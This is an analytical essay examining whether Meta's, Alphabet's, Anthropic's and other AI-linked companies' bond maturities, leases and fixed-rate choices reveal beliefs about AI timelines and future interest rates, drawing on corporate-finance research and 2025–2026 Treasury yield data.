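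The exit also looked expensive. *Study*, by the investment newsletter findvalue23, puts the coupon on the $27.3 billion of bonds at 6.58%, when Meta's own bonds due in 2053 cost it 5.44%. It estimates the extra cost at about $6.5 billion by 2049, though the figure is closer to $5 billion after allowing for the venture's repayments. But IFR reported that the bonds rose by some 10 points when trading began, and on the repayment schedule assumed above, a price of 110 implies a yield of only about 5.6%. Investors seem to have treated Hyperion's debt as nearly the same as Meta's own, which makes sense given the guarantee. Most of the extra interest was therefore due to underpricing the bonds rather than to the exit.

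Hyperion also benefits Meta more than a bond does if interest rates fall. If the renewal rents only cover the venture's fixed costs, Meta can keep renewing when rates rise and consider leaving when they fall. Lower rates would probably also raise the campus's resale value, which would reduce what Meta owes under the guarantee. Meta's own notes have a make-whole clause and offer no similar benefit. Meta is unlikely to leave just to save interest, though, because it would still need somewhere else to put its computers.

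Within nine days, Meta promised payments until 2065 and kept the right to leave a data center in 2033. That right is most useful to a company that doesn't know how much computing power it will need in eight years, and would be of little use to one certain of an AI boom by 2030. Meta's stated reason for the short leases was "long-term strategic flexibility".

### Promises that no bond list includes

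Meta's other leases together are much larger than its Hyperion lease. At the end of March 2026 it had signed $182.88 billion of leases that had not yet begun, three times the value of its bonds, with terms of up to thirty years. It also had $237.67 billion of other non-cancelable commitments, mostly for cloud capacity, servers, data centers and similar purchases.

Nikkei, the Japanese newspaper, put such obligations at the five largest US technology companies at $1.65 trillion, eight times the total four years earlier. Ma (2026), in *After a nearly 1,000% surge, the AI debt orgy can't last forever*, compares this with the $1.35 trillion of debt on the same companies' books. The rating agency Moody's estimated off-balance-sheet deals at $1.2 trillion, of which more than $820 billion was for data centers still under construction. Companies often disclose these debts, which Nikkei calls "hidden",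 in the notes to their accounts, and many of the debts will move onto the balance sheet when the data centers open.

These totals combine commitments that give very different protection against rising interest rates. A company that agrees to a fixed rent for twenty years gains when rates jump, much as it would if it had issued a twenty-year bond, because a new tenant would have to pay enough to cover the landlord's higher borrowing costs. An order for chips to be delivered next year gives almost no such protection. More than a third of Meta's $237.67 billion falls due by the end of 2027. If rents are mostly fixed, the hyperscalers have more protection against rising rates than their bonds suggest, but outsiders can't tell how much more without seeing the leases.

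Long leases are also weak evidence of AI timelines. A landlord with a twenty-year mortgage on a data center wants a tenant for about as long, so a company that needs the building has to sign a long lease or, as Meta did, guarantee the landlord's debt in some other way.

### Companies with weaker credit

CoreWeave, which rents out computers full of AI chips, cannot sell forty-year bonds at one percentage point over Treasuries. It owed $25.1 billion at the end of March 2026, with 47% due by the end of 2027 and 83% by the end of 2030, according to its quarterly accounts (CoreWeave 2026).

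CoreWeave's newest large loan, signed that March, shows how little its choice of a fixed or floating rate can reveal about its managers' expectations for interest rates. Lenders committed $8.5 billion until 2032, about $4.5 billion of it at SOFR plus 2.25 points and the rest at a fixed rate of 2 points over Treasuries. CoreWeave must hedge at least 95% of the floating part within set periods after the borrowing window closes in June 2027, which leaves at most about $225 million floating. The lenders insisted on this because a jump in rates could leave CoreWeave unable to pay them, so it must hedge whatever its managers expect rates to do.

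The length of these loans depends on CoreWeave's customers. OpenAI has promised to pay CoreWeave up to about $11.9 billion through October 2030, according to CoreWeave's annual report, as quoted on a wiki page titled *Primary documents*. A lender that relies on such contracts, and on chips that lose value quickly, has good reason to want its money back by about the time the contracts end. CoreWeave's terms have improved as lenders became more comfortable with the business. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) described the March loan as CoreWeave's first with an investment-grade rating, at an interest rate of around 6%.

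### How the AI labs borrow

The labs that build the most advanced models are probably the most likely to have short timelines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's October 2026 filing to sell shares as showing that Anthropic plans to have AI improve AI and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. If any borrower's debts reflect a belief in transformative AI, Anthropic's should.

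Most of the borrowing on Anthropic's behalf pays for chips and the buildings that house them. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. Separate project companies raised about $15.2 billion to build five data centers for Anthropic, and Google guaranteed part of the rent. The table lists the main debts with public terms.

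| Debt | Size | Interest rate | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip leasing company, safest part | $6 billion | Treasury yield + 1 point | Anthropic's rent, then Broadcom |
| Chip leasing company, middle part | $24 billion | 5.75% | Anthropic's rent, then Broadcom |
| Chip leasing company, riskiest part | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Anthropic's rent and the chips |
| Lake Mariner data center | $3.2 billion | 7.75% | Rent, partly backed by Google |
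| Broadcom notes for chip rent | up to $42 billion | 9%, or 13% in a breach | Anthropic |

Anthropic signed the agreement for the Broadcom notes in March 2026. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Anthropic can use the notes only in place of paying equipment rent it owes Broadcom, not to raise cash. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt every quarter instead of paying it, so $100 of rent covered by the notes would grow to $156 of debt after five years.

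Anthropic also has a bank credit line, which companies use like an overdraft. The line it opened in 2025 runs for five years (SiliconANGLE, 2025). It was about to grow to $15 billion before the share sale, according to AInauten's *Anthropic Finalizing $15 Billion Pre-IPO Credit Facility*, which summarizes a Bloomberg report.

Less is known about OpenAI's debts. It arranged a $4 billion credit line in 2024, and its contract with CoreWeave supports debt that CoreWeave owes. xAI, Elon Musk's lab, now belongs to SpaceX (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). SpaceX's $25 billion bond sale in 2026 isn't evidence about AI alone, because lenders were also financing rockets and satellites. If Musk believes his prediction that interest rates will go to zero, he should prefer floating-rate debt to long-term fixed-rate debt.

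### Beliefs or lenders' terms

None of this looks like an attempt to profit from rising rates. If rates jumped five points two years into a five-year loan at 5.75%, the borrower would gain about $12.50 per $100, or less if it repaid some of the loan along the way. If the same jump came five years into one of Meta's thirty-year bonds, Meta would gain $43.50 per $100.

Anthropic may not have been able to borrow for longer. In June 2026 it had no credit rating, according to Semafor's *Liz's view*. People familiar with the deal told Semafor that some lenders turned down the $4.5 billion that Broadcom did not back because they could not see detailed accounts. Those who did lend charged 2.75 points more than on the middle part of the debt. Part of that difference reflects Broadcom's support, and part reflects that lenders on the riskiest debt are repaid last.

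Anthropic's leases are better evidence because its managers presumably had the same timeline in mind when they agreed to each one. Anthropic leases chips for five years but a data center in Kentucky for twenty, according to a filing by the landlord, TeraWulf, cited in capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The building will outlast the chips, so the length of each contract depends on how long the lender or landlord could still sell the asset if Anthropic failed.

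A lab that expects short timelines might be content with five-year debt anyway, because it expects either to be rich or to have lost the race by the time the debt falls due. The labs' existing debts could reflect either this view or lenders' caution. If Anthropic gains a strong credit rating after its share sale, it will be able to choose between five-year and thirty-year bonds, and its choice will be better evidence of its timelines than anything it has signed so far. It may not need to borrow for a while, since by Mowshowitz's count it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, although its commitments to buy computing power came to roughly $800 billion.

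Anthropic's older debts suggest that it accepted whatever financing it could get. Between 2023 and 2025, Amazon invested $8 billion in the company through convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Managers who were confident that AI would make their company enormously valuable should have tried hard to avoid giving lenders that right. A plain loan of the same size at 9% would have cost only $720 million a year in interest. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic recorded a loss of about $80 billion because the rise in its share price had made its notes much more valuable to their holders.

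## Why companies choose long maturities and fixed rates

Lenders largely dictated terms to CoreWeave and Anthropic, but Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft could have sold many different mixes of bonds. Their bonds are evidence of their beliefs only if they chose the mix with a forecast of interest rates in mind. Economic research that predates AI borrowing found that finance chiefs do consider interest rates, but mostly current ones, and that companies also choose long fixed-rate bonds for several reasons unrelated to any forecast.

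### What finance chiefs told a survey

The best-known evidence about motive comes from Graham and Harvey (2001), who sent questionnaires to more than 4,400 companies in February 1999 and got answers from 392 finance chiefs. The finance chiefs rated seven possible reasons for choosing between short-term and long-term debt, from 0 (not important) to 4 (very important). The second column gives the share who answered 3 or 4, and the other two give average ratings.

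| Reason | Important or very important | Small companies | Large companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the maturity of debt to the life of assets | 63% | 2.69 | 2.46 |
| Borrow long to avoid refinancing in "bad times" | 49% | 2.05 | 2.29 |
| Borrow short when short-term rates are low compared with long-term rates | 36% | 1.79 | 2.01 |
| Borrow short while waiting for long-term rates to fall | 29% | 1.66 | 1.93 |
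| Borrow short so that shareholders keep more of the return on new projects | 9% | 1.03 | 0.80 |
| Borrow short until the credit rating improves | 9% | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Borrow short to discourage risky projects | 4% | 0.62 | 0.40 |

Both reasons on the survey's list that concern market interest rates are reasons to borrow short-term. The list did not include borrowing long-term because rates are expected to rise, so the survey can't show how common that motive is. Companies that borrow short-term while waiting for rates to fall would presumably borrow long-term if they expected a rise, but they weren't asked about this.

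In answer to a separate question, about 46% of the finance chiefs said that issuing debt when interest rates are particularly low was important to them, and large companies rated this reason higher than small ones did. A treasurer can follow that rule without a forecast, by comparing today's rates with past ones. Alphabet's forty-year notes of 2020, at 2.25%, fit this rule well, but Meta's 2025 notes fit it badly because 5.750% was not low compared with rates in recent years.

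Meta's choice suggests that its managers were probably not confident that long-term rates would soon return to their 2020 level. If they had been, they would have had good reason to borrow short-term and wait, as 29% of the finance chiefs said they do. But many people who never think about AI also doubt that rates will fall that far.

Fewer than one in ten companies answered the questionnaire, and probably few of them resembled a company that borrows $30 billion in a day. People also don't always report their own motives accurately, so economists have looked for the same behavior in borrowing records.

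### Did companies borrow long before rates rose?

In *The maturity of debt issues and predictable variation in bond returns*, Baker, Greenwood and Wurgler (2003) tested whether US companies as a group timed their long-term borrowing well between 1953 and 2000. For each year they calculated the *long-term share*, the fraction of new corporate borrowing due in more than a year. They then compared the return on twenty-year government bonds over the following three years with the return on Treasury bills, which mature within a year.

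When long-term bonds return less to investors, they cost the companies that issued them less. After the 25% of years in which companies did the largest share of their borrowing long-term, long bonds returned 5.2 percentage points less than bills over three years. After the 25% with the smallest share, they returned 21.8 points more. So companies borrowed more long-term shortly before long-term debt turned out to be cheap, and less shortly before it turned out to be expensive. The pattern tended to be strongest among large companies with investment-grade ratings, the companies most like the hyperscalers.

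Firms could have produced this result without skill at forecasting, by borrowing long whenever rates looked low. The long-term share was high when inflation, the real short-term rate and the gap between long and short yields were low. Measures of market conditions like these explained about 45% of the movement in the share. They also predicted bond returns, so a treasurer with this habit would have done well over these decades. Baker and colleagues believe that managers were trying to time the market, but they also write that firms "do not have inside information about the course of interest rates".

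The view that technology companies issue AI bonds to lock in current interest rates assumes that they know something about future rates that bond buyers don't. Evidence that managers responded to published inflation figures does not support that assumption, because bond buyers could see the same figures.

Butler, Grullon and Weston (2004), in the working paper *Can Managers Successfully Time the Maturity Structure of Their Debt Issues?* (published in final form in 2006), replied that even the modest version was an illusion. They traced it to the early 1980s, when the Federal Reserve, under Paul Volcker, tightened policy sharply to end high inflation and the government began a long run of large deficits. Long bonds returned 2.3% a year less than bills before 1982 and 6.7% a year more afterwards. Companies reacted to the higher relative cost of long-term debt by borrowing shorter. The data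 therefore contain one period with a high long-term share and poor bond returns, followed by another with a lower share and good returns. Because the share and returns shifted at about the same time, the share appears to predict returns.

When Butler and colleagues allowed for a single shift around 1982, the long-term share no longer predicted bond returns. They also generated 10,000 pairs of random series that shifted halfway through but were otherwise unrelated. In the real data, a long-term share one standard deviation above average went with a bond return about 2.4 points lower the next year, compared with an average of 2.5 points lower in the random data.

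A defender of market timing could answer that a good forecaster would have wanted to catch the large change in rates after 1981, so removing it removes most of the test. With one large episode in half a century, the data can't settle the matter. *Market Timing of Long-Term Debt Issuance*, published by the Bank of Canada, describes the evidence as mixed and notes that the early results also weaken when researchers use company-level data and allow for rights to repay or demand repayment early.

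A manager who borrows long because of an interest-rate forecast reveals a belief, though, even if the forecast is poor, and Butler and colleagues accept that many managers do try to borrow this way. Whether the forecasts are any good matters to an outsider who wants to learn about AI itself. If managers can't predict interest rates, then discovering that Meta's treasurer expected a jump in rates would reveal what the treasurer believed but give no one else much reason to expect a jump.

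Neither study could have detected the choice Meta made in 2025, because their data divide debt at one year, so five-year and forty-year notes both count as long-term.

### Fixed or floating

A company can use a swap to change from fixed to floating rates without changing its repayment dates. The choice between fixed and floating rates is therefore a cleaner test of interest-rate views than the choice of maturity, as long as the researcher counts the swaps. In *Hedging or Market Timing?*, Faulkender (2005) counted them for new debt issued by US chemical companies between 1994 and 1999, combining each company's swaps with the terms of its debt to find its final interest-rate exposure.

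The companies' choice between fixed and floating rates depended largely on the slope of the yield curve, the gap between long-term and short-term rates. When long-term rates were far above short-term ones, the companies preferred floating rates. Faulkender attributes this to "speculation or myopia" instead of hedging. A speculator chooses a floating rate because they expect short-term rates to rise less than the curve implies, while a myopic manager chooses one because it lowers this year's interest bill.

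Meta did the reverse in October 2025, when it accepted a forty-year coupon well above its five-year one and apparently kept the fixed rate. A wish to report lower interest costs in 2026 can't explain that choice.

A company might borrow at fixed rates because it always does, or because it expects rates to rise. In *The Two Sides of Derivatives Usage*, Chernenko and Faulkender (2011) separated these two motives using data on swaps at 1,854 US companies for up to ten years between 1993 and 2003. They reasoned that a company's need for protection against interest rates should change slowly, because its business does. They therefore treated a company's average position over the years as its hedge, and movements away from that average mostly as bets. A company that expects rates to rise by more than the yield curve implies should fix more of its debt than it usually does.

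Changes over time were about as large as the differences between companies, and they followed the yield curve, as Faulkender had found earlier. The changes were larger at companies where top managers' pay depended more on the share price. So companies bet on interest rates, and technology companies that pay their executives heavily in shares may be especially likely to.

By this standard, the hyperscalers' fixed rates look like a standing policy. Microsoft and Meta both sold forty-year fixed-rate notes before ChatGPT came out, and a company that borrows almost entirely at fixed rates every year doesn't depart from its average by doing so again. But the method could miss a growing fear of higher rates at a company whose debt is already all fixed, because the company could show that fear only by lengthening its debt or signing extra swaps. Meta's record shows no steady lengthening and no sign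 of such swaps.

If the hyperscalers' debt contains a bet, their finance chiefs are probably the ones making it. Chava and Purnanandam (2007), in *Determinants of the floating-to-fixed rate debt structure of firms*, found that the chief financial officer's incentives strongly influence the mix of fixed and floating debt, while the chief executive's do not. The effect appeared only where boards monitored the finance chief loosely. Zuckerberg's views on superintelligence are therefore probably a poor guide to the reasoning behind Meta's notes.

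### Asset life and repayment dates

Matching the maturity of debt to the life of the asset, the most popular reason in the 1999 survey, has the advantage of requiring no forecast. A company that borrows for five years to pay for a thirty-year building must refinance several times at unknown rates, while its income from the building may stay the same. If it borrows for thirty years to buy chips, it will still be repaying the debt long after it has stopped using them.

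Data centers combine long-lived and short-lived assets. Suppose that buildings, land and power connections last 30 years and chips last six, and that a company matches the average maturity of its bonds to the average life of what it buys. The 19-year average maturity of Meta's October 2025 bond sale would then fit a project that spends 54% of its budget on the long-lived assets. The 15-year average of Alphabet's February 2026 dollar bond sale would fit one that spends 38% on them. These shares look high if chips take most of the budget. But a company could pay for chips out of current profits and borrow only for buildings, in which case even Meta's average maturity would be shorter than the 30-year life of the assets.

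Financing tied to particular assets, such as Anthropic's leases and the Hyperion bonds, follows the principle closely, so explaining its maturities doesn't require a theory about interest rates.

Asset matching explains the hyperscalers' ordinary bonds less well. Microsoft's 2016 and 2017 bonds had an average maturity of 17 years, close to Meta's 19, though Microsoft was partly paying for LinkedIn, which has no definite lifespan. Long bonds are common. Badoer and James (2016), in *The Determinants of Long-Term Corporate Debt Issuances*, counted 1,620 unsecured bonds with maturities over 20 years that 472 US companies sold between 1987 and 2009. The bonds were worth $590 billion in 2009 dollars and had a median maturity of just over 30 years. Matching doesn't easily explain bonds this long, especially since nearly all of these companies also regularly sold debt due in less than five years.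 By this standard, it was not unusual for Meta to sell five-year and forty-year notes on the same day.

Apple, for example, sold $3 billion of thirty-year bonds in 2013, and commentators asked how anyone could lend to a technology company for so long. The same question about the notes Meta sold in 2025 doesn't depend on AI either.

Refinancing risk explains the mix of short and long notes better than matching does. A company that fears having to borrow in a bad year will want its debts to come due in different years. Six of the finance chiefs who answered Graham and Harvey's survey volunteered that they spread out maturities to limit how much they must refinance in any one year. Meta's October 2025 note sale spreads $30 billion over six repayment dates between 2030 and 2065, with no more than $6.5 billion due on any of them. If Meta had sold only thirty-year notes to bet on an early jump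 in rates, it would owe the whole $30 billion in 2055.

Refinancing worries are a kind of pessimism about lenders becoming scarce or demanding wider spreads, which can happen even while interest rates in general fall. In the survey, companies with a lot of debt rated this reason at 2.55, against 1.95 for those with little. Oracle has more cause for concern than Meta, which could pay off $4 billion of notes in 2030 with a fraction of its savings. If companies borrowed long mainly because they feared refinancing, we would expect Oracle to borrow longer than its richer rivals. It did, with about 41% of the notes it issued in the year to May 2025 due in 2054 or later.

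### Buyers who want long bonds

All of these motives start with the borrower. It is also possible that companies sell forty-year bonds because particular investors want them.

A life insurer that has promised pensions in 2060 wants an asset that pays out in 2060. If the government sells fewer long-term bonds, insurers must compete for the remainder, which raises the price of long-term bonds and makes long-term borrowing cheaper. Greenwood, Hanson and Stein (2010), in *A Gap-Filling Theory of Corporate Debt Maturity Choice*, argue that companies then sell more long-term bonds to fill the gap.

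In their model, a company has a target share of long-term debt, z, for reasons such as asset matching. Moving away from the target costs it something, and a number θ measures how fast that cost grows. If long-term debt is expected to cost e more than short-term debt, the best share of long-term debt, f, is

f = z − e/θ

Suppose θ is 0.10 and the company's target long-term share is 50%. If strong demand from buyers makes long-term debt 1% cheaper than short-term debt (e = −0.01), the company raises its long-term share to 60%. A company with plenty of cash has a smaller θ because it can more easily handle a maturity mix that is off target. With a θ of 0.05, the share would rise to 70%.

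A company can respond to a price difference that everyone can see, without predicting interest rates better than a bank or hedge fund, because it has to borrow anyway and can do so on a scale that traders can't match. Greenwood and colleagues estimate that traders would have needed a $423 billion position to absorb a typical shift in the maturity of US government debt in 2005. In a one-in-100 bad year, that position would have lost about $98 billion, roughly two-thirds of all the money in the hedge funds that specialized in such trades.

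They found that companies fill 30% to 40% of the gap when the government changes the maturity of its borrowing. If the Treasury moved $100 billion from long-term to short-term debt, companies would move $30 billion to $40 billion from short-term to long-term debt. Something else, such as the state of the economy, could drive both the Treasury's and companies' choices. To address this, the researchers isolated the part of the government's maturity choice that moved with the size of its total debt, which mostly reflects past budgets, and the estimates barely changed.

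The response is stronger for the longest bonds. Badoer and James attribute this to the greater capital that traders must risk to exploit mispricing in long-term bonds. Between 1994 and 2009, the price of twenty-year Treasury bonds was about five times as volatile as that of two-year notes, so few traders will bet against the high prices that a shortage of long-term bonds causes.

In 2001 the US Treasury stopped selling thirty-year bonds altogether, which provided a natural experiment. According to CFA Institute's *The Determinants of Long-Term Corporate Debt Issuances (Digest Summary)* (2016), thirty-year Treasuries then produced unusually high returns, as one would expect if they had suddenly become scarce. Companies sold more bonds of over thirty years, and those with ratings of A− or better increased their share of such bonds more than companies with BBB ratings did. The long-term share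 of all corporate borrowing rose from 19.9% in 2000 to 30.1% in 2001, by the count of Greenwood and colleagues. This swing is far larger than anything in the hyperscalers' records that one might be tempted to attribute to AI. (It covers all debt over a year, so the comparison is loose.)

Butler, Gao and Uzmanoglu found in *Maturity Clienteles and Corporate Bond Maturities* that the maturities of new corporate bonds have become much shorter over the past forty years, partly because insurers own a smaller share of the market. If other companies sell fewer long bonds, insurers may be more eager to buy the hyperscalers' forty-year notes.

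Government and corporate borrowing may be linked differently in countries with small bond markets. Grundy, van Bekkum and Verwijmeren (2024), in *Complementarity of Sovereign and Corporate Debt Issuance*, study countries that often went for long periods without selling any long-term government bonds. They see the two kinds of debt as complements in such countries, where a government bond can help establish a market that companies then use.

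Alphabet sold its century bond in sterling at 6.125%, a high coupon. An issuer gains more from a jump in rates when its bond has a small coupon. If rates everywhere rose by five points, an issuer could gain at most $62.50 per $100 on a very long bond with a 3% coupon, compared with $44.90 at 6.125%. A company betting on a worldwide rise in rates would therefore want its longest debt in a currency with low interest rates, such as the franc or the yen, provided it could find buyers there. Alphabet borrowed in both currencies but chose sterling for its hundred-year notes. That choice more likely reflects demand from British pension funds and insurers, which have traditionally bought very long bonds, than a bet on rates.

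But gap filling does not explain why Meta kept the fixed rate on its forty-year notes. If Meta sold the notes only because investors paid well for them, it could have swapped the payments into floating rates and returned to whatever exposure it preferred. Its managers were therefore at least content with the fixed rate.

Investors also limit how much they lend to any one company. The Investment Company Act of 1940, for example, requires a US mutual fund that calls itself diversified to hold no more than 5% of its assets in any one issuer across most of its portfolio, and many funds set lower limits for themselves. Suppose a $10 billion fund may lend Meta no more than 2% of its assets. Once it owns $200 million of Meta's notes, it can't buy more, and Meta must find other lenders, such as insurers who want forty-year notes or European funds that want euros. Selling notes in six different maturities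 reaches more kinds of lender, though each lender's limit still applies.

These limits should lead a company to borrow in more maturities and currencies as its debt grows. Alphabet has done this, borrowing in six currencies since the start of 2025. The same limits are one reason Meta would have struggled to sell $30 billion of thirty-year notes in a day.

### Hedging, and when it favors floating debt

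Chernenko and Faulkender explain their evidence on hedging with a 1993 model by Froot, Scharfstein and Stein. Outsiders know less about a project than the company's managers do, so they usually charge more to fund a good project than it deserves. The company therefore benefits from having enough cash of its own whenever good projects appear.

Suppose a company earns $100 before interest, owes $10 in interest and wants to invest $90. If it has floating-rate debt and its interest bill rises to $20, it must either cut the project by $10 or raise expensive outside funding. With a fixed rate, it can still invest the full $90. But if its earnings rise to $110 whenever interest rates rise, floating-rate debt is the better hedge, since $110 less $20 still leaves $90. Chernenko and Faulkender found that, among companies that invest heavily, those whose earnings rise with short-term rates use more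 floating-rate debt than those whose earnings fall.

A believer in AI would therefore not necessarily fix rates. Someone at Alphabet who expects AI to raise interest rates probably also expects it to raise Alphabet's earnings, so floating-rate debt would cost more in the years when Alphabet could best afford it. Hedging would still favor fixed rates if the boom made Alphabet want to invest even more than it earned, which fairly describes the hyperscalers in 2026. So whether hedging gives a believer a reason to fix rates depends on whether earnings or investment needs would grow faster.

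If Meta's $58.75 billion of notes had floating rates, a five-percentage-point rise in interest rates would cost it about $2.9 billion more a year. But Meta would also earn about $2.7 billion more a year on the $53.4 billion of short-dated bonds it holds, once it had reinvested the money at the new rates. It could therefore have had floating rates on nearly all of its debt in March 2026 with little effect on its cash, at least until it spent those savings on data centers.

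Smaller borrowers have a stronger reason to hedge. Vickery, in research for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that small firms with limited access to credit take fixed-rate loans significantly more often than others. Among AI borrowers, the companies that build data centers with private loans fit this description, though their lenders often require them to fix the rate anyway.

### Why good news favors short-term debt

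The theories so far assume that lenders are well informed about the borrower. In 1986 the economist Mark Flannery studied what lenders can infer from a company's choice of maturity when managers know more than lenders do, and his conclusion is the opposite of the usual reading of AI bonds.

Suppose lenders see two companies as equally risky and charge each a credit spread of two percentage points. The first company's managers know that good results next year will cut their spread to one point, while the second's know that bad results will raise theirs to three. A ten-year loan costs either company $20 per $100 in spread, but ten one-year loans cost the first company $11 and the second $29. The strong company therefore prefers to borrow short and the weak one to borrow long, so lenders can treat a request for a long loan as a bad sign. The weak company would be tempted to borrow short to look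 strong, so the signal works only if the fees for frequent renewal are high enough to deter it.

In 1991, Douglas Diamond added the risk that lenders may refuse to renew a short-term loan after one disappointing year, even if the business would have recovered. In his model, companies with the best ratings face little of this risk and borrow short-term. Companies with middling ratings borrow long-term to avoid it, and the weakest borrow short-term because nobody will lend to them for longer.

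CoreWeave's short loans fit the last group. Alphabet and Microsoft don't fit the first, because they are among the most creditworthy companies in the world and have sold bonds that run for decades. Few finance chiefs say they reason this way, either. Only 9% told Graham and Harvey that they borrow short while waiting for a better credit rating, and this reason mattered more to companies rated as junk (1.18 on the four-point scale) than to investment-grade ones (0.66).

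Oracle fits the theory best. It sold many of its longest bonds before S&P cut its rating in July 2026, and managers who expected a downgrade would have had good reason to do so. But Oracle's spending plans were public, so lenders could have seen the risk of a downgrade too.

The signaling theories concern a company's own spread, while the argument about AI concerns the general level of rates, and a company can treat them separately. In 1992 the economist Sheridan Titman argued that a company that expects its credit to improve but fears a rise in interest rates should borrow short-term, so that its spread can fall when its credit improves, and use a swap to pay a fixed rate, to protect itself if rates rise generally. Fenn, Post and Sharpe (1996), in *Debt Maturity and the Use of Interest Rate Derivatives by Nonfinancial Firms*, also analyzed maturity and swaps as a single decision, using 1994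 data on more than 4,000 companies.

Someone at Meta who was confident both of a coming AI boom and of Meta's success in it would be in Titman's position. In Meta's 2025 sale, the spread was about 0.60 points wider on the forty-year notes than on the five-year ones. If Meta had sold five-year notes and signed a forty-year swap, it would have fixed the general rate without paying for a forty-year spread. It would have saved that difference, or $27 million a year on $4.5 billion, for as long as it could renew at the lower spread. It would still have gained from a jump in rates. (Swap rates differ a little from Treasury yields, and Meta would have had to post collateral if rates fell, so the true saving would be somewhat smaller.)

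Meta sold forty-year notes instead, paying extra to protect itself against a rise in its own credit spread. That protection is worth buying if Meta might become a weaker company. The risk of a general rise in interest rates can't explain the purchase by itself, since a swap covers that risk for less. A company as rich as Meta might pay extra just to avoid the nuisance of renewing its debt.

### What the companies have said

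The hyperscalers' public explanations are brief and seldom about maturity. Amy Hood's remark that Microsoft would seek outside funding when it looked attractive comes closest to describing market timing. If she meant the price of Microsoft's debt, she was more likely thinking of its spread, which had fallen since 2017, than of interest rates, which had risen.

Oracle plans to use the money from its new notes first to repay older debts, which is consistent with a concern about refinancing. Meta said it kept the Hyperion leases short for flexibility, which suggests uncertainty about demand for computing power but doesn't explain its forty-year notes.

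None of these statements mentions a forecast that AI will raise interest rates. This is weak evidence that the companies have no such forecast, because companies often describe their reasons for borrowing in general terms. A finance chief who expected rates to jump would also have no reason to tell lenders before borrowing at current rates.

### What each motive predicts

The table compares a belief in short AI timelines with other reasons for choosing long maturities and fixed rates. The first row describes a manager who expects AI to raise interest rates within about ten years, cares about the gain from fixed-rate debt and has enough cash not to worry about refinancing. All the rows are simplified, since real companies act on several motives at once.

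| Motive | Maturity | Currency | Swaps | Timing | Where it parts from a belief in near AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will soon raise rates | Mostly around 30 years, with few short notes | Low-coupon currencies for the longest bonds | Pays fixed, perhaps on more than it owes | Borrows longer as timelines shorten, before yields rise | – |
| Timing by visible rates | Long when long-term rates look low | Wherever borrowing looks cheap | Floats when the yield curve is steep | Follows past and present yields | Borrows shorter when long yields are high, whatever the AI news |
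| Asset matching | 20 to 30 years for buildings, five or six for chips | Where the assets earn their income | Pays fixed on floating loans for long-lived assets | Follows construction | Short debt for chips, even with a jump in rates expected |
| Refinancing risk | Spread over many years | Several, in case one market closes | Little use, since swaps don't fix the spread | Borrows longer as its own credit weakens | Repayments spread out, with no concentration at 30 years |
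| Investor demand | Wherever buyers are short of bonds | Where pension funds and insurers want long bonds | Free to swap back to floating | Follows government borrowing | Long bonds even at high coupons, and no need to keep the fixed rate |
| Limits on holdings of one issuer | More varied as debt grows | More varied as debt grows | No prediction | Follows the amount borrowed | Variety increases even if beliefs don't change |
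| Hedging | No strong prediction | Matches foreign earnings | Fixed or floating, depending on how earnings move with rates | Stable over time | Floating if AI raises earnings along with rates |
| Private news about credit quality | Short after good news, long before bad | No prediction | Good news and a fear of higher rates: borrows short and pays fixed | Borrows long before its own spread widens | Confidence in the company's success favors short debt |

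## Why long-term yields rose in 2026 and how borrowers responded

When Meta sold its forty-year notes on October 30, 2025, the thirty-year Treasury yielded 4.66%. Within a year it yielded a percentage point more, which made fixing the earlier rate look like a good decision. Supporters of the lock-in reading could take this as the start of the jump in rates that AI is supposed to cause, but only if AI pushed yields up and the companies then behaved like borrowers who expected rates to go much higher.

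### From the 2025 low to the 2026 peak

Treasuries returned 6.3% in 2025 (The Straits Times, *US 30-year treasury yield rises to highest level since 2002*, 2026). That is more than a year's interest, so yields fell overall, despite a sell-off in April when President Trump announced new tariffs. On October 22 the thirty-year yield was 4.54% (Dow Jones, *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.427%*, 2026) and the ten-year yield was 3.95% (Dow Jones, *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.086%*, 2026). Neither has been as low since. Meta sold its notes eight days later and Alphabet sold its fifty-year notes in early November, so both borrowed when yields were near their low, as a treasurer who watches only current rates would have tried to do.

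The table shows the later yields. Its figures up to November 2026 come from the same series, including Dow Jones' *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.234%* (2026) and *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 4.845%* (2026). The last row comes from 方's *美國11月就業爆冷減少6千人 公債殖利率週五全面走低* (2026).

| Date | Ten-year yield | Thirty-year yield | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 22, 2025 | 3.95% | 4.54% | 0.59 |
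| End of 2025 | 4.15% | 4.83% | 0.68 |
| February 27, 2026 | 3.96% | 4.63% | 0.67 |
| October 5, 2026 | 5.31% | 5.66% | 0.35 |
| November 25, 2026 | 4.85% | 5.23% | 0.39 |
| December 4, 2026 | 5.05% | 5.39% | 0.34 |

The war on Iran began after trading ended on February 27 and raised oil prices. In May the thirty-year yield reached its highest level since 2007. It fell back, then reached a new high in August, and the Treasury Department responded within a day by expanding its purchases of its own long-dated bonds. The yield passed 5.61% in late September, its highest level since 2002, and peaked on October 5.

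Most of what lenders now earn is a real return. 第一财经's *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (2026) reports that inflation-linked Treasuries yielded 2.93% at ten years and 3.31% at thirty years on December 3. Ordinary Treasuries yielded 5.07% and 5.42% that day. The difference, a rough measure of expected inflation, was about 2.1% a year at both maturities.

### The Federal Reserve and the deficit

In the first part of the rise, from February 27 to May 27, the ten-year yield went up by 0.51 percentage points. *AI Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield*, by PIMCO's Karoui, uses Christensen and Rudebusch's model to attribute 0.38 points of this to investors' expectations of higher short-term rates and 0.13 to a higher term premium. Extra borrowing by AI companies should mostly affect the term premium, because it gives investors more long-term risk to hold, so on this estimate it caused at most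 about a quarter of the spring rise.

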